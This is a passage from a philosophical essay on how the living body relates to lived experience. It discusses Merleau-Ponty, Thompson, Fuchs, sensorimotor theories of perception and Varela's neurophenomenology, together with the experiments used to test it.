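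A new kind of form appears with living things. The rolls of oil last only while someone keeps the burner on, whereas a cell itself regulates the flow of energy that sustains it. According to Merleau-Ponty, a law can express a physical form, but understanding a living one also requires norms. A physicist can predict how the oil will move at a given temperature, but no temperature is better or worse for the oil. Each organism, by contrast, functions best in certain conditions and has its own way of reaching equilibrium, and it changes its surroundings accordingly.

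Merleau-Ponty's third order is the human one, in which behaviour becomes symbolic. People deal with things that have a use and a meaning in their culture, and they learn these meanings by perceiving what others do. They also work, meaning they transform their surroundings and make new ones. To do this, they have to see a thing as something that could change other things, not only as it is now.

Merleau-Ponty's example of consciousness in this order is a footballer in the middle of a game. The player experiences the pitch as full of lines and openings that call for certain moves, rather than as an object that looks different from different places, and each move changes the pitch as the player experiences it. He concluded that consciousness at this moment is nothing other than the interplay of surroundings and action. It is a way the whole animal engages with its world, rather than something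 inside the player that comes between sensory input and muscle movement.

For Thompson, matter, life and mind are all forms that differ in how far each achieves individuality. Life has some of the inwardness that philosophers usually reserve for the mind, and the mind has some of the outwardness that they reserve for bodies. Thompson uses life as the third term, where Merleau-Ponty used behaviour. He updates Merleau-Ponty's scheme with the theory of autopoiesis, which he uses to trace the steps from the cell to the conscious subject.

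The scheme gives good reason to think that living things differ from mere mechanisms and that minds have precursors in nature. It is weakest at the step most important to the explanatory gap. Merleau-Ponty describes the soap bubble and the cell from the outside, but the football pitch as the player experiences it. "Form" may apply to all three, but the gap concerns exactly this change of standpoint. Chalmers could say that form is one more case of structure and dynamics. Thompson raises the objection that a being without experience might play football in the same way, and his reply depends on the argument against zombies.

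### Fuchs's two aspects of one living being

Fuchs, who takes the term "body–body problem" from Hanna and Thompson, combines features of the earlier and later versions. He treats a living being as basic and as having two aspects, as in the 2003 version. These aspects are the living body that physiologists study and the lived body, as in Thompson's later work. Fuchs compares them to the two sides of a coin, which belong together but hide each other. In German, the processes of living and experiencing are *Leben* and *Erleben*.

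Hanna and Thompson treated the aspects as properties that an animal has regardless of how anyone looks at it. Fuchs ties them to two attitudes, which Husserl called the personalistic and the naturalistic. The doctor in Fuchs's example switches from the first to the second when she stops greeting the patient and starts examining the eyes. Fuchs also denies that either aspect causes the other.

Suppose someone who is about to lose her job becomes anxious, and a brain scan shows increased activity in her amygdala, a region involved in fear. According to Fuchs, the scan shows a small part of a process that also includes her body, her situation and her past, and only the wider process explains why she is anxious. In his view, neither the brain activity nor the anxiety causes the other, at least in the usual sense in which a cause comes before a separate effect.

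Fuchs still wants experience to affect what the body does. He appeals to circular causality, in which the parts of a system sustain the whole while the whole limits what the parts can do. When someone speaks, nerve endings release acetylcholine, which makes the tongue muscles contract. Those muscles could contract in many other ways, but they follow this pattern because the person is saying this sentence. No new force acts on the muscles, just as a whirlpool does not push the water that forms it.

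But if living and experiencing are two aspects of a single process, neither is part of the other, and the wider process also has a physical side, which includes the whole body and its surroundings. A physiologist who studied all of that physical side could use it to explain the muscle movements, and it is unclear what experience would add to the explanation.

Fuchs also cites an experiment in which researchers presented monkeys with sounds and touches at the same time, and trained some to attend to the sounds and others to the touches. After six weeks, the auditory area of the brain had expanded in the first group and the area for touch in the second. This shows that attention, not just stimulation, shapes the brain. But attention also has a neural side, so the result doesn't settle whether experience itself makes the difference. Fuchs could reply that this objection separates two aspects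 of one process. But then the influence of experience on the body is just the influence of the whole organism on its parts, described differently.

Fuchs still faces Thompson's question of how a living body comes to be lived, even though in his view neither aspect produces the other. He says that the constant regulation between brain and body "brings forth" a basic feeling of being alive. To explain how, he would need the account of emergence that Thompson asks for.

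## How continuity of organization is meant to bridge the gap

Thompson starts with the single cell to explain how a living body comes to be lived. He thinks cells, animals and conscious subjects share one basic kind of organization, in which a system's processes keep one another going and set the system apart from its surroundings. This organization becomes more complex at each step from cell to subject. Thompson calls this the deep continuity of life and mind. If each step makes the next one intelligible, experience no longer seems added to a mechanism from outside.

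### A cell that regulates itself

Autopoiesis explains what makes a cell an individual. A molecule that has crossed the membrane is physically inside the cell, but Thompson (2011), in *Reply to Commentaries*, counts it as part of the cell only if it joins the reactions that sustain the cell's network. Otherwise it stays foreign, like a splinter in a finger. What belongs to the cell therefore depends on how the cell works, not on where an observer draws a line.

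Thompson takes chemical and computer models to show that a system could produce itself without adjusting its exchanges with its surroundings. The chemical models are micelles, or tiny clusters of soap-like molecules, that speed up the production of their own boundary, and the computer models simulate similar systems. Adaptivity is the ability to make these adjustments, and every known self-producing system in nature has it. It explains how conditions can be better or worse for a cell in a way that affects what the cell does.

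The philosopher Albert Newen objected that adaptivity then provides the whole explanation, and self-production is only a background condition. Thompson replied that adaptivity in a cell is a more complex form of self-production, because the cell is regulating its own self-production. This seems right about cells, because if a cell had nothing to keep going, no condition would be better for it than any other.

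### Why sugar is food for a bacterium

A bacterium that tumbles and swims towards sucrose shows how sense-making grows out of self-regulation. Receptors in its membrane respond to nearby sucrose, and a rising concentration keeps it swimming forward. This loop between sensing and moving serves the cell's self-production by leading it to fuel for the reactions that maintain it.

Whether sucrose is food for a bacterium depends on the bacterium's metabolism, so a chemist could describe a sucrose molecule completely without learning that it is food. For an organism that cannot digest sucrose, the same molecule is not food. Thompson follows Varela in saying that an organism's surroundings have a "surplus of significance" compared with the physical and chemical environment.

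Whether sucrose is food for an organism is still a matter of fact, because its metabolism either can use sucrose or cannot. Bacteria also swim towards some chemicals that they cannot metabolize. On Thompson's account, such a chemical attracts the bacterium without being food, and a bacterium that swims towards it makes a mistake by a standard that its own metabolism sets. Newen thought that such a standard requires the organism to represent a goal internally, and that otherwise there is only mechanism. Thompson answered that the standard arises from the cell's organization and lies in the relation between the cell and its surroundings, not in a content stored inside the cell.

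Other commentators worried that enactivists give the organism too much credit when they say it "brings forth" its world. The philosopher Donn Welton pointed out that the sucrose also draws the bacterium along. Thompson agreed, and said such talk had troubled him since he and Varela began writing *The Embodied Mind*, but he still thinks the relation is lopsided. A bird gliding on the wind depends on the wind, but it adjusts its wings to use the wind for its own ends, and the wind does nothing comparable.

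Thompson concludes that a cell has a kind of inwardness. He means that the cell's activity has its own purpose, which is to keep the cell going, and that the cell relates to its surroundings according to norms. This is more than having a space enclosed by a membrane. Enactivists also say that the bacterium has a perspective, because things in the water can be good or bad for it. But a biologist can establish all of this from outside, by studying what the cell needs and does, and none of it requires that there be something it is like to be the bacterium.

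### An animal that senses and moves

In most animals, a nervous system connects the sense organs to muscles and glands. Thompson argues that this system holds a many-celled body together as a single moving thing, much as self-production holds a cell together. The loop between sensing and moving runs through a network of neurons that sustains its own activity. This explains how the whole animal, and not just each of its cells, can be an agent.

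Thompson also uses this loop to explain something about experience, drawing on a distinction between two explanatory gaps that the philosophers Hurley and Noë made in *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness* (2003). The absolute gap concerns why brain activity comes with any experience at all. The comparative gap concerns why an experience is one way rather than another, for example why activity in one part of the brain goes with seeing rather than hearing, or with red rather than green. Hurley and Noë set the absolute gap aside and tried to bridge the comparative one.

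Hurley and Noë thought that neuroscientists would not find the answer by looking only at neurons, because nothing about a neuron's activity marks it as visual. They looked at sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways in which stimulation changes as a perceiver moves. When someone walks towards a radio, the sound gets louder and the radio fills more of her field of view. If she blinks, the view disappears for a moment but the sound does not change. On this account, seeing is a way of exploring the world that relies on a practical grasp of the patterns typical of vision. They argued that someone who understands these patterns will no longer be tempted to ask why they go with seeing and not with hearing, though she could always ask this about a patch of active cortex.

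### Seeing with the skin

Some of their evidence comes from sensory substitution. The neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita gave blind people a camera to wear on the head or shoulder. The camera controlled vibrators or electrodes on the back or thigh, which turned the image into a pattern of touch. At first the wearers felt only the touch. After practice, in some cases only a few minutes, they reported objects at a distance, some partly hidden behind others. This happened only if they moved the camera themselves. When the camera stayed still or someone else moved it, they continued to feel only touches on the skin.

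The signals went from the skin to the brain's touch area both before and after the change, so Hurley and Noë concluded that neither the sense organ nor the brain area explained it. The wearers had learned to use a different pattern. As in vision, objects loomed when the wearers approached and shifted to the right when the wearers turned left.

The experiments are good evidence that moving the camera helps people perceive distant objects, but weaker evidence that the experience became visual, since the wearers may still have been able to feel the touches if they paid attention. Hurley and Noë's safer claim is that the new experience resembled vision in its structure. Briscoe (2015), in *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution*, argues that the wearer's perceptual systems have to infer what is causing the stimulation. If so, movement could matter because controlling the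 camera supplies evidence for this inference, even if experience does not consist in sensorimotor skill.

Hurley and Noë found a similar effect within a single sense. The psychologist James Taylor studied a man who wore goggles that swapped left and right. At first, things on his left appeared to be on his right, and the world seemed to swing around when he turned his head. Later he also saw a ghostly copy of each object in its true place, and eventually he saw objects only where they were. He adapted piecemeal. After much cycling, he saw buildings the right way round, but the writing on their signs stayed reversed until he had practised reading.

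Another psychologist, Charles Harris, proposed that in such cases the wearer's sense of where his limbs are changes to match what he sees, while his vision does not adapt. On his account, the wearer becomes so used to the reversed view that it seems normal. Hurley and Noë replied that if the wearer ends up with the same skills on both accounts, his experience is also the same. But this follows only if experience depends on sensorimotor skill, which is the claim the goggle experiments were supposed to help support.

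### Rerouted cortex

Hurley and Noë also asked what happens when a brain area receives signals from an unusual source. They called the result dominance if the area keeps producing its old kind of experience, and deference if the experience changes to suit the new source.

In one experiment on deference, researchers operated on newborn ferrets so that nerves from the eye led to the hearing area on one side of the brain. That area developed a map of the visual field, and some of its cells came to respond to the orientation of lines. The researchers then used the normal side of the brain to train the ferrets to respond one way to lights and another to sounds. When shown lights that only the rewired side could detect, the ferrets gave the response they had learned for lights. Hurley and Noë conceded that a sceptic could accept this change of function and still doubt that the ferrets had visual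 experiences.

Brain scans show that the visual cortex is active when people who have been blind from an early age read Braille. When Leonardo Cohen and colleagues disrupted this activity with magnetic pulses, the readers made mistakes and reported missing dots, extra dots or dots that made no sense. In sighted people, similar pulses disturb sight but not touch. The age at which someone goes blind seems to matter. In another study, the visual cortex was active during Braille reading in four people who had lost their sight at an average age of eight and a half. Cohen's group found no such activity in people who had gone blind at fourteen or fifteen.

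Hurley and Noë's main example of dominance was the phantom limb. Some people who have lost an arm feel a stroke on the face in the missing arm as well. The standard explanation was that signals from the face had spread into the neighbouring arm area of the brain, which continued to produce feelings in the arm. Hurley and Noë suggested that this area did not defer to its new input because the experimenter did the stroking, so the patient's own movements made no difference to the signals. They predicted that the feeling would move to the face if patients stroked their own faces in front of a mirror. They had no worked-out explanation for synaesthesia, in which someone may experience yellow on hearing a word, even though they have explored the world normally since childhood.

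Later findings have changed both examples. Hurley and Noë wondered whether the pulses would produce feelings of touch in a blind person who was not reading. In 2008, Maurice Ptito and colleagues reported that pulses to the visual cortex made some blind Braille readers feel touches on their fingers. This supports the claim that the area had taken on a role in touch. It also suggests that an experience of touch does not require exploring at that moment, although past exploring may have shaped the cortex. In 2025, Hunter Schone, Tamar Makin and colleagues published scans of three people before and after the amputation of an arm. The brain's maps of the hand and lips had hardly changed, even years later. If signals from the face do not spread into the arm area, phantom sensations are not an example of dominance.

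The Braille studies still give good reason to think that the location of brain activity does not by itself determine what an experience is like. But they do not show that the explanation lies outside the brain, because rerouted cortex may also work differently from ordinary cortex. Hurley and Noë accepted that experience could depend entirely on neural properties, and claimed only that sensorimotor patterns make it more intelligible. They also assumed that there is something it is like to be the perceiver, so their account does not narrow the absolute gap.

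### Bodiliness and grabbiness

O'Regan, Myin and Noë (2005) then tried to explain why sensations feel like anything at all. In *Sensory consciousness explained (better) in terms of 'corporality' and 'alerting capacity'*, they compare a sensation to the feel of driving a Porsche. This feel consists in driving while knowing, in a practical way, that the car will leap forward at a touch of the accelerator, and no event in the driver's brain produces it. Similarly, feeling that a sponge is soft consists in exploring it with the practical knowledge that it will yield when squeezed.

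Thinking about a sponge can also draw on knowledge, but it doesn't feel like touching one. O'Regan, Myin and Noë explain this difference with two properties. Bodiliness, which they later called corporality, is the extent to which sensory signals change when the body moves. Grabbiness, or alerting capacity, is the extent to which a sudden change in those signals captures attention. Suppose a woman is looking at her grandmother. If she turns her head, what she sees changes at once, and if her grandmother's glasses vanished, their disappearance would draw the woman's gaze. When she only remembers her grandmother, turning her head doesn't change the memory, and she could forget what the glasses looked like without noticing.

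Both properties are measurable, so the theory predicts how sensory different states should feel. Sight, hearing and touch score highly on both, while thoughts score highly on neither. A headache grabs attention but changes little with movement, which might explain why it seems to be inside us and is often hard to locate.

In related work that Thompson discusses, Myin and O'Regan listed four features of sensory experience: it imposes itself on the perceiver, seems to be going on continuously, is hard to put into words, and belongs to someone. They used bodiliness and grabbiness to explain the first two. Experience is hard to describe in the way a skill is, since people often cannot say how they do what they can do. It belongs to the perceiver because she is devoting her capacities to what she perceives.

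The theory gives a plausible account of how seeing differs from thinking. But thoughts can be conscious too. In *Skill, corporality and alerting capacity in an account of sensory consciousness*, O'Regan, Myin and Noë (2005) say that their measure tracks how sensory a state is, not consciousness as such. They also leave aside self-awareness and the difference between being awake and being unconscious. They therefore explain why some conscious states feel sensory and others do not, a narrower question than why any state is conscious.

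### What makes an experience mine

Thompson agrees with much of this theory but thinks it leaves out the subject, whom a skill requires. O'Regan and Noë had written that a missile guidance system has "mastery" of how its input changes as it tracks a plane. Thompson objects that this mastery is only something an observer attributes to the missile, because the missile does not produce and maintain itself as the bacterium does. He would therefore base the theory on the enactive account of autonomous agents.

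Adding an agent is still not enough for Thompson, because experience also has what he calls "mineness". When someone picks up a bottle, she experiences the bottle as something other than herself and the grasping as her own, without having to check whose it is. Myin and O'Regan already assume this when they describe the other features, since they say that an experience imposes itself on *me* and seems to be going on in *me*. But their explanation of how experience belongs to someone only covers her access to objects. It may explain how she comes to see the woolly red of a carpet, but not why her *seeing* of the carpet feels like hers.

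One could reply that she is merely ready to turn her attention to her own seeing. Thompson asks whether she feels this readiness. If she does, the feeling is part of what needs explaining. If she does not, an unconscious disposition has to explain something present in her experience now. The second possibility may trouble a materialist less than Thompson expects, because materialists already hold that processes nobody feels can add up to experience. A critic could also deny that perception includes any sense of mineness beyond awareness of its object, which would weaken the objection because it depends on that phenomenological description.

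The two sides also disagree about how experience relates to attention. Thompson discusses Ned Block's example of someone deep in conversation who suddenly notices that a drill has been rattling outside. O'Regan and Noë say she did not hear the drill until she noticed it. Thompson, following Husserl, replies that the noise must already have been affecting her to draw her attention, and he thinks she was living through it without picking it out as an object. But a noise could affect her brain without her experiencing it. Thompson admits that if she had been unable to use the sound at all, the example would give no reason to think she had experienced it.

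For Thompson, then, a subject is a sensing and moving animal that also has pre-reflective bodily self-awareness. He adopts the philosopher Dorothée Legrand's proposal about how this awareness arises. If someone reaches for a cup and her intention matches both her arm's movement and what she sees and feels of it, she experiences her body as the place where perception and action meet. This could explain why people feel at one with their bodies when they act, and why the feeling might break down if the signals failed to match. But a scientist could describe this match without mentioning experience, so one can still ask why it feels like anything.

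### From one kind of inwardness to another

The philosopher Charles Siewert asked Thompson how the inwardness of living things relates to the inwardness of a subject, and whether he meant to show how the first develops into the second. Thompson answered that life's inwardness is a precursor of subjectivity, but added, "I do not show how the one can be built up to the other". He said that a full account of consciousness would need to show this, and that doing so belongs to the body–body problem.

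The admission matters because Thompson's case for continuity uses "inwardness" both for a cell's having purposes and norms and for there being something it is like to be a subject. He thinks minds arose as sense-making became more complex, without evolution adding anything to life from outside. In his view, the complex forms then transformed the simpler ones, as human culture changes what and how people eat. This would explain why no single moment in evolution looks like the arrival of an extra ingredient. But if a bacterium can make sense of its surroundings without experience, Thompson still has to explain why an animal that does so in a more complex way has experience.

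## Varela's neurophenomenology as a method for the hard problem

Varela doubted that theory alone could explain why some living bodies have experience. He thought the science of mind lacked a method for studying experience, and he proposed neurophenomenology to supply one. In this research programme, trained subjects' descriptions of their experience and measurements of the brain constrain each other. Varela introduced it in *Neurophenomenology* (1996), a reply to Chalmers subtitled "A Methodological Remedy for the Hard Problem".

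Varela agreed with Chalmers that experience is irreducible and that functional explanations leave it out. But he thought adding an "extra ingredient", such as Chalmers's basic laws, would not help, because it would be one more abstract principle with no connection to lived experience.

### Experience without a method

Varela argued that cognitive science helped create the hard problem. By the 1990s, researchers had computational and connectionist models of vision, movement and memory in which experience played no role. Jackendoff, who had named the mind–mind problem, accepted this, writing that consciousness "is not good for anything". Functionalists tried to restore a role for experience by combining accounts of separate abilities into a single theory. But they built and checked the theory almost entirely with data from external observation, and Varela thought this left its link to experience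 vague.

Philosophers who defended the first-person character of experience had no method for studying it either. John Searle argued that consciousness is irreducible, but that this has no deep consequences. He also thought that nobody can observe their own consciousness, because the observing and the thing observed would be the same state. Varela pointed out that Searle nonetheless listed twelve basic features of consciousness, without explaining how he had found them or how anyone could check them. Jackendoff hoped that people would settle disagreements about experience in an atmosphere of mutual trust, but Varela thought they needed training and shared standards.

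This is a plausible account of why experience came to seem like an extra that does nothing, but it does not show that better descriptions would remove the explanatory gap. Levine's argument about pain does not depend on poor descriptions of pain. Someone who could describe her pain in perfect detail could still ask why the firing of C-fibres feels that way. Descriptions can help only if they also change what scientists look for in the brain and what they accept as an explanation, as Varela hoped they would.

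### Putting beliefs aside

Varela took his method from Husserl's phenomenological reduction, which is unrelated to reducing experience to the brain. It begins with the epoché, a temporary suspension of one's usual beliefs about whatever one is examining. Suppose Anna wants to describe what it is like to wait for the kettle to boil. She already believes, for example, that she is impatient and that impatience feels like tension. She lets these thoughts pass without trying to stop them, and turns her attention from the kettle to the waiting itself.

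Anna then varies the experience in her imagination, asking whether it would still be waiting if she had no idea what was coming or didn't care. Varela used the term "invariants" for the features that stay the same through these changes. Anna has to put them into words or drawings that other people can use, or her findings remain private. She also has to practise, since the attitude is fragile and beginners soon fall back on their opinions.

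Although phenomenologists wrote a great deal about the theory of the epoché, they wrote little about how to do it. In *Neurophenomenology* (2003), Lutz and Thompson therefore borrow from Buddhist mindfulness training, which has much more detailed instructions. They describe the epoché as a repeating cycle in which the subject suspends her beliefs, redirects her attention from the object to the act of experiencing it, and stays receptive to whatever appears. A trainer or interviewer can help by asking open questions.

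Psychologists had tried to build a science on self-observation before Varela. Wilhelm Wundt, Edward Titchener and the Würzburg school all used trained observers in the decades around 1900, but their laboratories could not agree, for instance, on whether people use mental images to solve problems. Varela thought this was because the experimenters told their subjects what to look for, so the reports increasingly reflected the experimenters' theories. The epoché is supposed to prevent this by having people set aside what they expect to find.

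It is hard to tell from outside whether someone has succeeded in doing that. People who train together and share a vocabulary may agree because of the training, as Titchener's observers may have done. Agreement between subjects is therefore weak evidence by itself, but it becomes stronger if their descriptions also predict something the experimenter can measure independently.

Training may also change the experience it is supposed to reveal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised this objection in 1993 against *The Embodied Mind*, which had recommended Buddhist practice. Varela replied that there is no standard for which experiences count as real or normal. Lutz and Thompson add that people who learn to taste wine notice more in it than before, and that nobody concludes they have learned nothing about taste. This answers the charge that trained observation must distort experience, but Lutz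 and Thompson accept that researchers still have to find out whether results from trained people apply to everyone else.

### Reciprocal constraints

The working hypothesis of neurophenomenology is that accounts of the structure of experience and their counterparts in cognitive science constrain each other. Most researchers already accept that science can help us understand experience. Varela added that a disciplined description of experience should count for or against a theory of the brain. If a neuroscientist proposes that the experience of the present depends on synchronized activity across the brain, Varela would judge the proposal partly by whether it makes sense of how people experience duration. He did not apply this test to theories about matters remote from experience, such as how a neurotransmitter diffuses.

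Varela contrasted his approach with arguments that treat a resemblance as an explanation. In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different picture and the viewer's experience alternates between them. Researchers had found neurons in monkeys whose activity changed with what the monkeys apparently saw, and Francis Crick treated such findings as an explanation of this kind of visual consciousness. Varela objected that the findings did not explain how those neurons relate to the rest of the brain or what makes their activity an experience. The neurophenomenologists Cosmelli and Thompson (2007) later proposed using rivalry to study how the flow of experience changes over time.

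Varela's main example was the experienced present. When Anna listens to a tune, each note sounds like a continuation of the one before it and leads her to expect another. Husserl called the hold on what has just passed "retention" and the openness to what is about to come "protention", and thought every moment of experience includes both. A present with this structure conflicts with the picture of time as a line of separate instants, but Varela thought it fit the way the brain works, because distant groups of neurons need a minimum amount of time to coordinate their activity.

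In a 1999 essay, Varela distinguished three timescales of roughly a tenth of a second, one second and ten seconds. Elementary neural events take place on the shortest scale. On the middle scale, groups of neurons in different parts of the brain synchronize and then fall out of synchrony, a process he matched to the experienced present. Describing and narrating what happened takes place on the longest scale. On his account, the experienced present lasts for some time because the brain takes time to form a coordinated pattern, and the past lingers in it because each pattern develops out of the previous one.

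The proposal shows how Husserl's description could guide research by directing attention to how large patterns form and break up instead of to single neurons. But Varela's criticism of Crick applies here too. A neural process may last as long as the experienced present and carry traces of its own past, but these features don't explain why it comes with any experience. A pendulum's motion also depends on its motion a moment earlier. Varela could answer that he never meant the match to be enough on its own, and that researchers would have to test and refine it with further descriptions and measurements.

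### Seeing a shape in random dots

Antoine Lutz, Jean-Philippe Lachaux, Jacques Martinerie and Varela tried the method in an experiment published in 2002. The brain responds differently each time a person sees the same stimulus, and researchers often treat this as noise and average it out. Lutz's team suspected that much of the variation depends on the person's state when the stimulus arrives, for example whether her mind has wandered.

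Four people took part. In each trial, the subject looked for seven seconds at a pattern of dots without depth cues. The pattern then changed slightly, so that differences between what the two eyes saw made an illusory three-dimensional shape emerge. The subject pressed a button as soon as the whole shape had appeared and then briefly described the experience. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity throughout (electroencephalography, or EEG).

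Before the recordings, the subjects practised the task many times and learned to attend to *how* the shape appeared. Some already knew how to carry out the epoché. The experimenters guided others with open questions, such as what they had felt before and after the image appeared. One answer described a growing sense of expectation, followed by a feeling of confirmation without surprise. The subjects developed their own categories in conversation with the experimenters, who then grouped the trials by how prepared the subject had felt:

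| Category | What subjects described |
|---|---|
| Steady readiness | They felt present and well prepared, responded at once, and usually experienced the shape as a continuation or confirmation. |
| Fragmented readiness | They had made an effort to be ready, but were tired or slightly distracted, and the shape came as a small surprise. |
| Unreadiness | The shape surprised them and interrupted a memory, plan or fantasy. |

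Two subjects became distracted spontaneously. The other two distracted themselves on purpose by fantasizing, thinking about plans or picturing something. One of these two also reported a state of open attention without active preparation, which nobody else described.

The researchers analysed the EEG separately for each category. They looked mainly at phase synchrony, which is high when the rhythms at different electrodes keep a steady timing relative to each other. Lutz and Thompson illustrate the results with one subject's 154 trials of steady readiness and 38 of spontaneous unreadiness. When he was ready, synchrony appeared early among the electrodes at the front of his head and continued through the trial. He pressed the button after 300 milliseconds on average. When he was unready, no stable pattern preceded the shape. The shape's appearance disrupted the timing between the front and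 back of his head, a new frontal pattern formed slowly, and he took 600 milliseconds on average to respond.

In all four subjects, gamma activity (30 to 70 cycles per second) at the front of the head was stronger before the shape appeared in prepared trials than in unprepared ones, while slower rhythms were weaker. The details of the synchrony varied widely between people, but each person's pattern remained stable over several sessions on different days. This suggests that averaging across people would have hidden real differences between them.

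Thompson prefers to call this a pilot study, and accepts the limitations that Piccinini (2010) raised in *How to Improve on Heterophenomenology*. Four people are too few to show how common such patterns are. Because two of them distracted themselves deliberately, the change in their EEG may reflect fantasizing or planning rather than a feeling of being unprepared. The subjects also described each trial after pressing the button, so someone who noticed that she had been slow might have concluded that she had been distracted. Her report would then partly repeat the information in her reaction time. A stronger test would be whether the descriptions predict brain activity better than reaction times do.

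The study also used only half of Varela's hypothesis, since the descriptions guided the analysis of the EEG but the EEG did not lead anyone to revise a description. Lutz and Thompson cite work on epilepsy by Michel Le Van Quyen and Claire Petitmengin as a preliminary example of influence in both directions. Many patients notice warning signs minutes or hours before a seizure, and recordings can show a change in brain activity several minutes before one begins. The recordings give interviewers a reason to ask about a period that patients might otherwise ignore, and neurologists can use the patients' descriptions to decide which period of brain activity to examine.

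A companion paper, *Toward a neurophenomenology as an account of generative passages* (Lutz, 2002), calls the method a fruitful heuristic, meaning a useful guide to discovery. The experiment supports this claim, because the descriptions picked out patterns in data that researchers would often have averaged away. Varela said explicitly that first-person accounts should be more than heuristic, and he wanted them to help decide whether a theory of the brain is correct. In this experiment, no theory's correctness depended on what the four participants reported.

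### Interviews and experienced meditators

Later researchers have tested whether careful description lets people notice something they would otherwise miss. Skeptics usually cite a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that people are often wrong about why they act as they do. Lutz and Thompson reply that these mistakes concerned the *causes* of mental states, and that a phenomenological description leaves causes out.

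Petitmengin and colleagues studied the question experimentally in 2013. In an earlier experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, subjects chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Subjects missed about 80 per cent of the switches and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Petitmengin's group repeated the procedure, but for some choices an interviewer helped the subject describe how she had made the decision. With this help, subjects detected 80 per cent of the switches.

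Petitmengin's technique is now called the microphenomenological interview. The interviewer keeps the subject's attention on one moment and asks how it unfolded, not why. Olivares, Vargas and colleagues (2015), in *Neurophenomenology revisited*, call such methods "second-person" because the description comes out of an exchange between two people. The result with the photographs is good evidence that the interviews improve performance, but weaker evidence that the descriptions were accurate, since dwelling on a choice may simply help someone remember which face she picked.

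In 2024, Fynn-Mathis Trautwein, Aviva Berkovich-Ohana and colleagues combined such interviews with brain recordings. They asked 46 long-term meditators to weaken their sense of being an embodied self while a scanner measured the magnetic fields their brains produced. Activity in the high-beta band, which is slower than gamma, fell in several regions, including the posterior medial cortex, deep in the back of the brain. The drop there came mainly from a subgroup who described radical changes, such as losing the sense of acting or of perceiving from a particular place. The size of the drop correlated with the changes the researchers identified from the interviews, but not with the meditators' scores on standard self-report measures.

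This study supports Varela more strongly than the 2002 experiment does. The sample was larger, the team had registered its plan in advance, and the interviews revealed a difference that a simpler kind of self-report missed. The study also bears directly on the lived body. Husserl held that the body provides the "here" from which a person perceives things in space, and some of these meditators described experience without any such location. Their reports suggest that experience can continue when the sense of having a bodily standpoint fades, although their living bodies were working as usual. This does not refute Husserl, because the meditators may not have been perceiving objects in space at the time.

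In 2025, Ruby Potash, Matthew Sacchet and colleagues published a study of a single meditator with more than 20,000 hours of practice. Over 29 sessions, they recorded EEG while the meditator entered the jhanas, a series of states of deep absorption that Buddhist texts describe, and collected ratings of the experience. Measures of synchrony between brain rhythms distinguished these states less well than measures that detect more irregular relations between brain areas. Varela and Lutz had hypothesized that synchrony was the neural signature of experience, so the result counts against relying on it alone.

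Potash and colleagues also identified the meditator's state more accurately by combining ratings of attention with the brain data than by using brain data alone. The same person decided which state had occurred and supplied the ratings, so the two could be expected to agree. This weakens the result as evidence that first-person reports add information. Data from one expert also cannot show how the states appear in other people's brains.

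Another line of work uses a mathematical model to connect descriptions of experience with brain activity. Lars Sandved-Smith, Antoine Lutz and colleagues set out a framework for this "deep computational neurophenomenology" in 2025, but did not report a new experiment. A researcher first uses descriptions of an experience to decide what the model should contain, for example how strongly a meditator's expectations hold her attention. The model describes a system that keeps updating its expectations about the world and about its own states. The researcher then uses the model to predict behaviour and brain activity. If the predictions fail, the researcher can revise the model or question the description.

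Husserl would have objected, because he thought mathematics could not capture the essential features of experience. According to Lutz's *Introduction* (2004), Varela and three co-editors argued in 1999 that this view was out of date because the mathematics of self-organizing systems could describe forms and changes that the physics of Husserl's day could not. Zahavi answered that Husserl also had a transcendental reason. Consciousness is a condition for anything to appear at all, including whatever a mathematical model describes, and new mathematics does not change this. A model may still make a description precise enough to test, which is all the experimental programme needs.

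### What better correlations leave unexplained

Bayne (2004), in *Closing the gap?*, asked what neurophenomenologists are trying to do and whether their programme is distinctive. According to Lutz, he found their framework inconsistent because it treats experience as an autonomous, irreducible realm yet aims to discover the causal principles behind it. He also thought that the phenomenological method was no different from introspection. Lutz answered that phenomenology often relies on noticing an experience as it happens, whereas introspection involves a more active reflection on its objects. He added that the label matters less than examining experience more than casually. This is a fair defence of the practice, but it does not answer the charge of inconsistency.

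The experiments produce correlations between descriptions and brain activity, which sharpens Bayne's question about the gap. Stewart (2019), in *Neurophenomenology, Enaction, and Autopoïesis*, argues that correlations alone make the hard problem worse. The more exactly researchers know which pattern of synchrony accompanies a feeling of readiness, the more striking it is that they cannot say why that pattern should feel like anything. Thompson himself has made a similar point, writing with Noë (2004) that nobody has a clue how neural processes give rise to experience, and that scientists would therefore not recognize a sufficient neural basis for it even if they were looking at one.

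A defender of Varela can reply that the objection assumes the wrong standard of explanation, under which scientists must derive experience from a description of the brain that leaves experience out. No amount of data could meet that standard. Varela instead proposed building "meaningful bridges" between two domains, neither of which reduces to the other. An explanation would then be a detailed account in which each side helps to correct the other and people can recognize their own experience. *Neurophenomenology, an Ongoing Practice of/in Consciousness* (2012) defends this reading, arguing that critics who classify Varela as an idealist, a dualist or an identity theorist have overlooked his claim to offer a remedy rather than a theory.

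The reply is convincing as a defence of the research, since psychologists can find out a great deal about readiness, pain or absorption without knowing why there is experience, just as chemists worked out how elements combine without a theory of why there is matter. It is less convincing as a remedy for the hard problem. Varela's 1996 paper described neurophenomenology as a potential solution to that problem, but by 2003 Lutz and Thompson were separating the hard problem from what they called the explanatory gap, the practical difficulty of relating first-person accounts to scientific ones. They wanted to bridge this gap and did not claim to answer the metaphysical question on its own terms, since they rejected its opposition of "mental" and "physical". Kirchhoff and Hutto object in *Never Mind the Gap* that Varela's talk of two irreducible domains keeps that opposition in place.

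The experiments cannot decide between materialism and dualism. A materialist who identifies readiness with a pattern of brain activity would expect the 2002 results, and so would a dualist who thinks that laws of nature connect the two. The results also do not show that experience itself affects the brain, because the brain activity that accompanies a feeling of readiness might produce the faster response by itself. If zombies are possible, a zombie version of one of Lutz's subjects would give the same reports and produce the same EEG. Varela would have rejected the comparison, because the experimenters could sort the trials only by understanding what it is like to feel ready or distracted.

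## Dennett's heterophenomenology and the phenomenologists' objections

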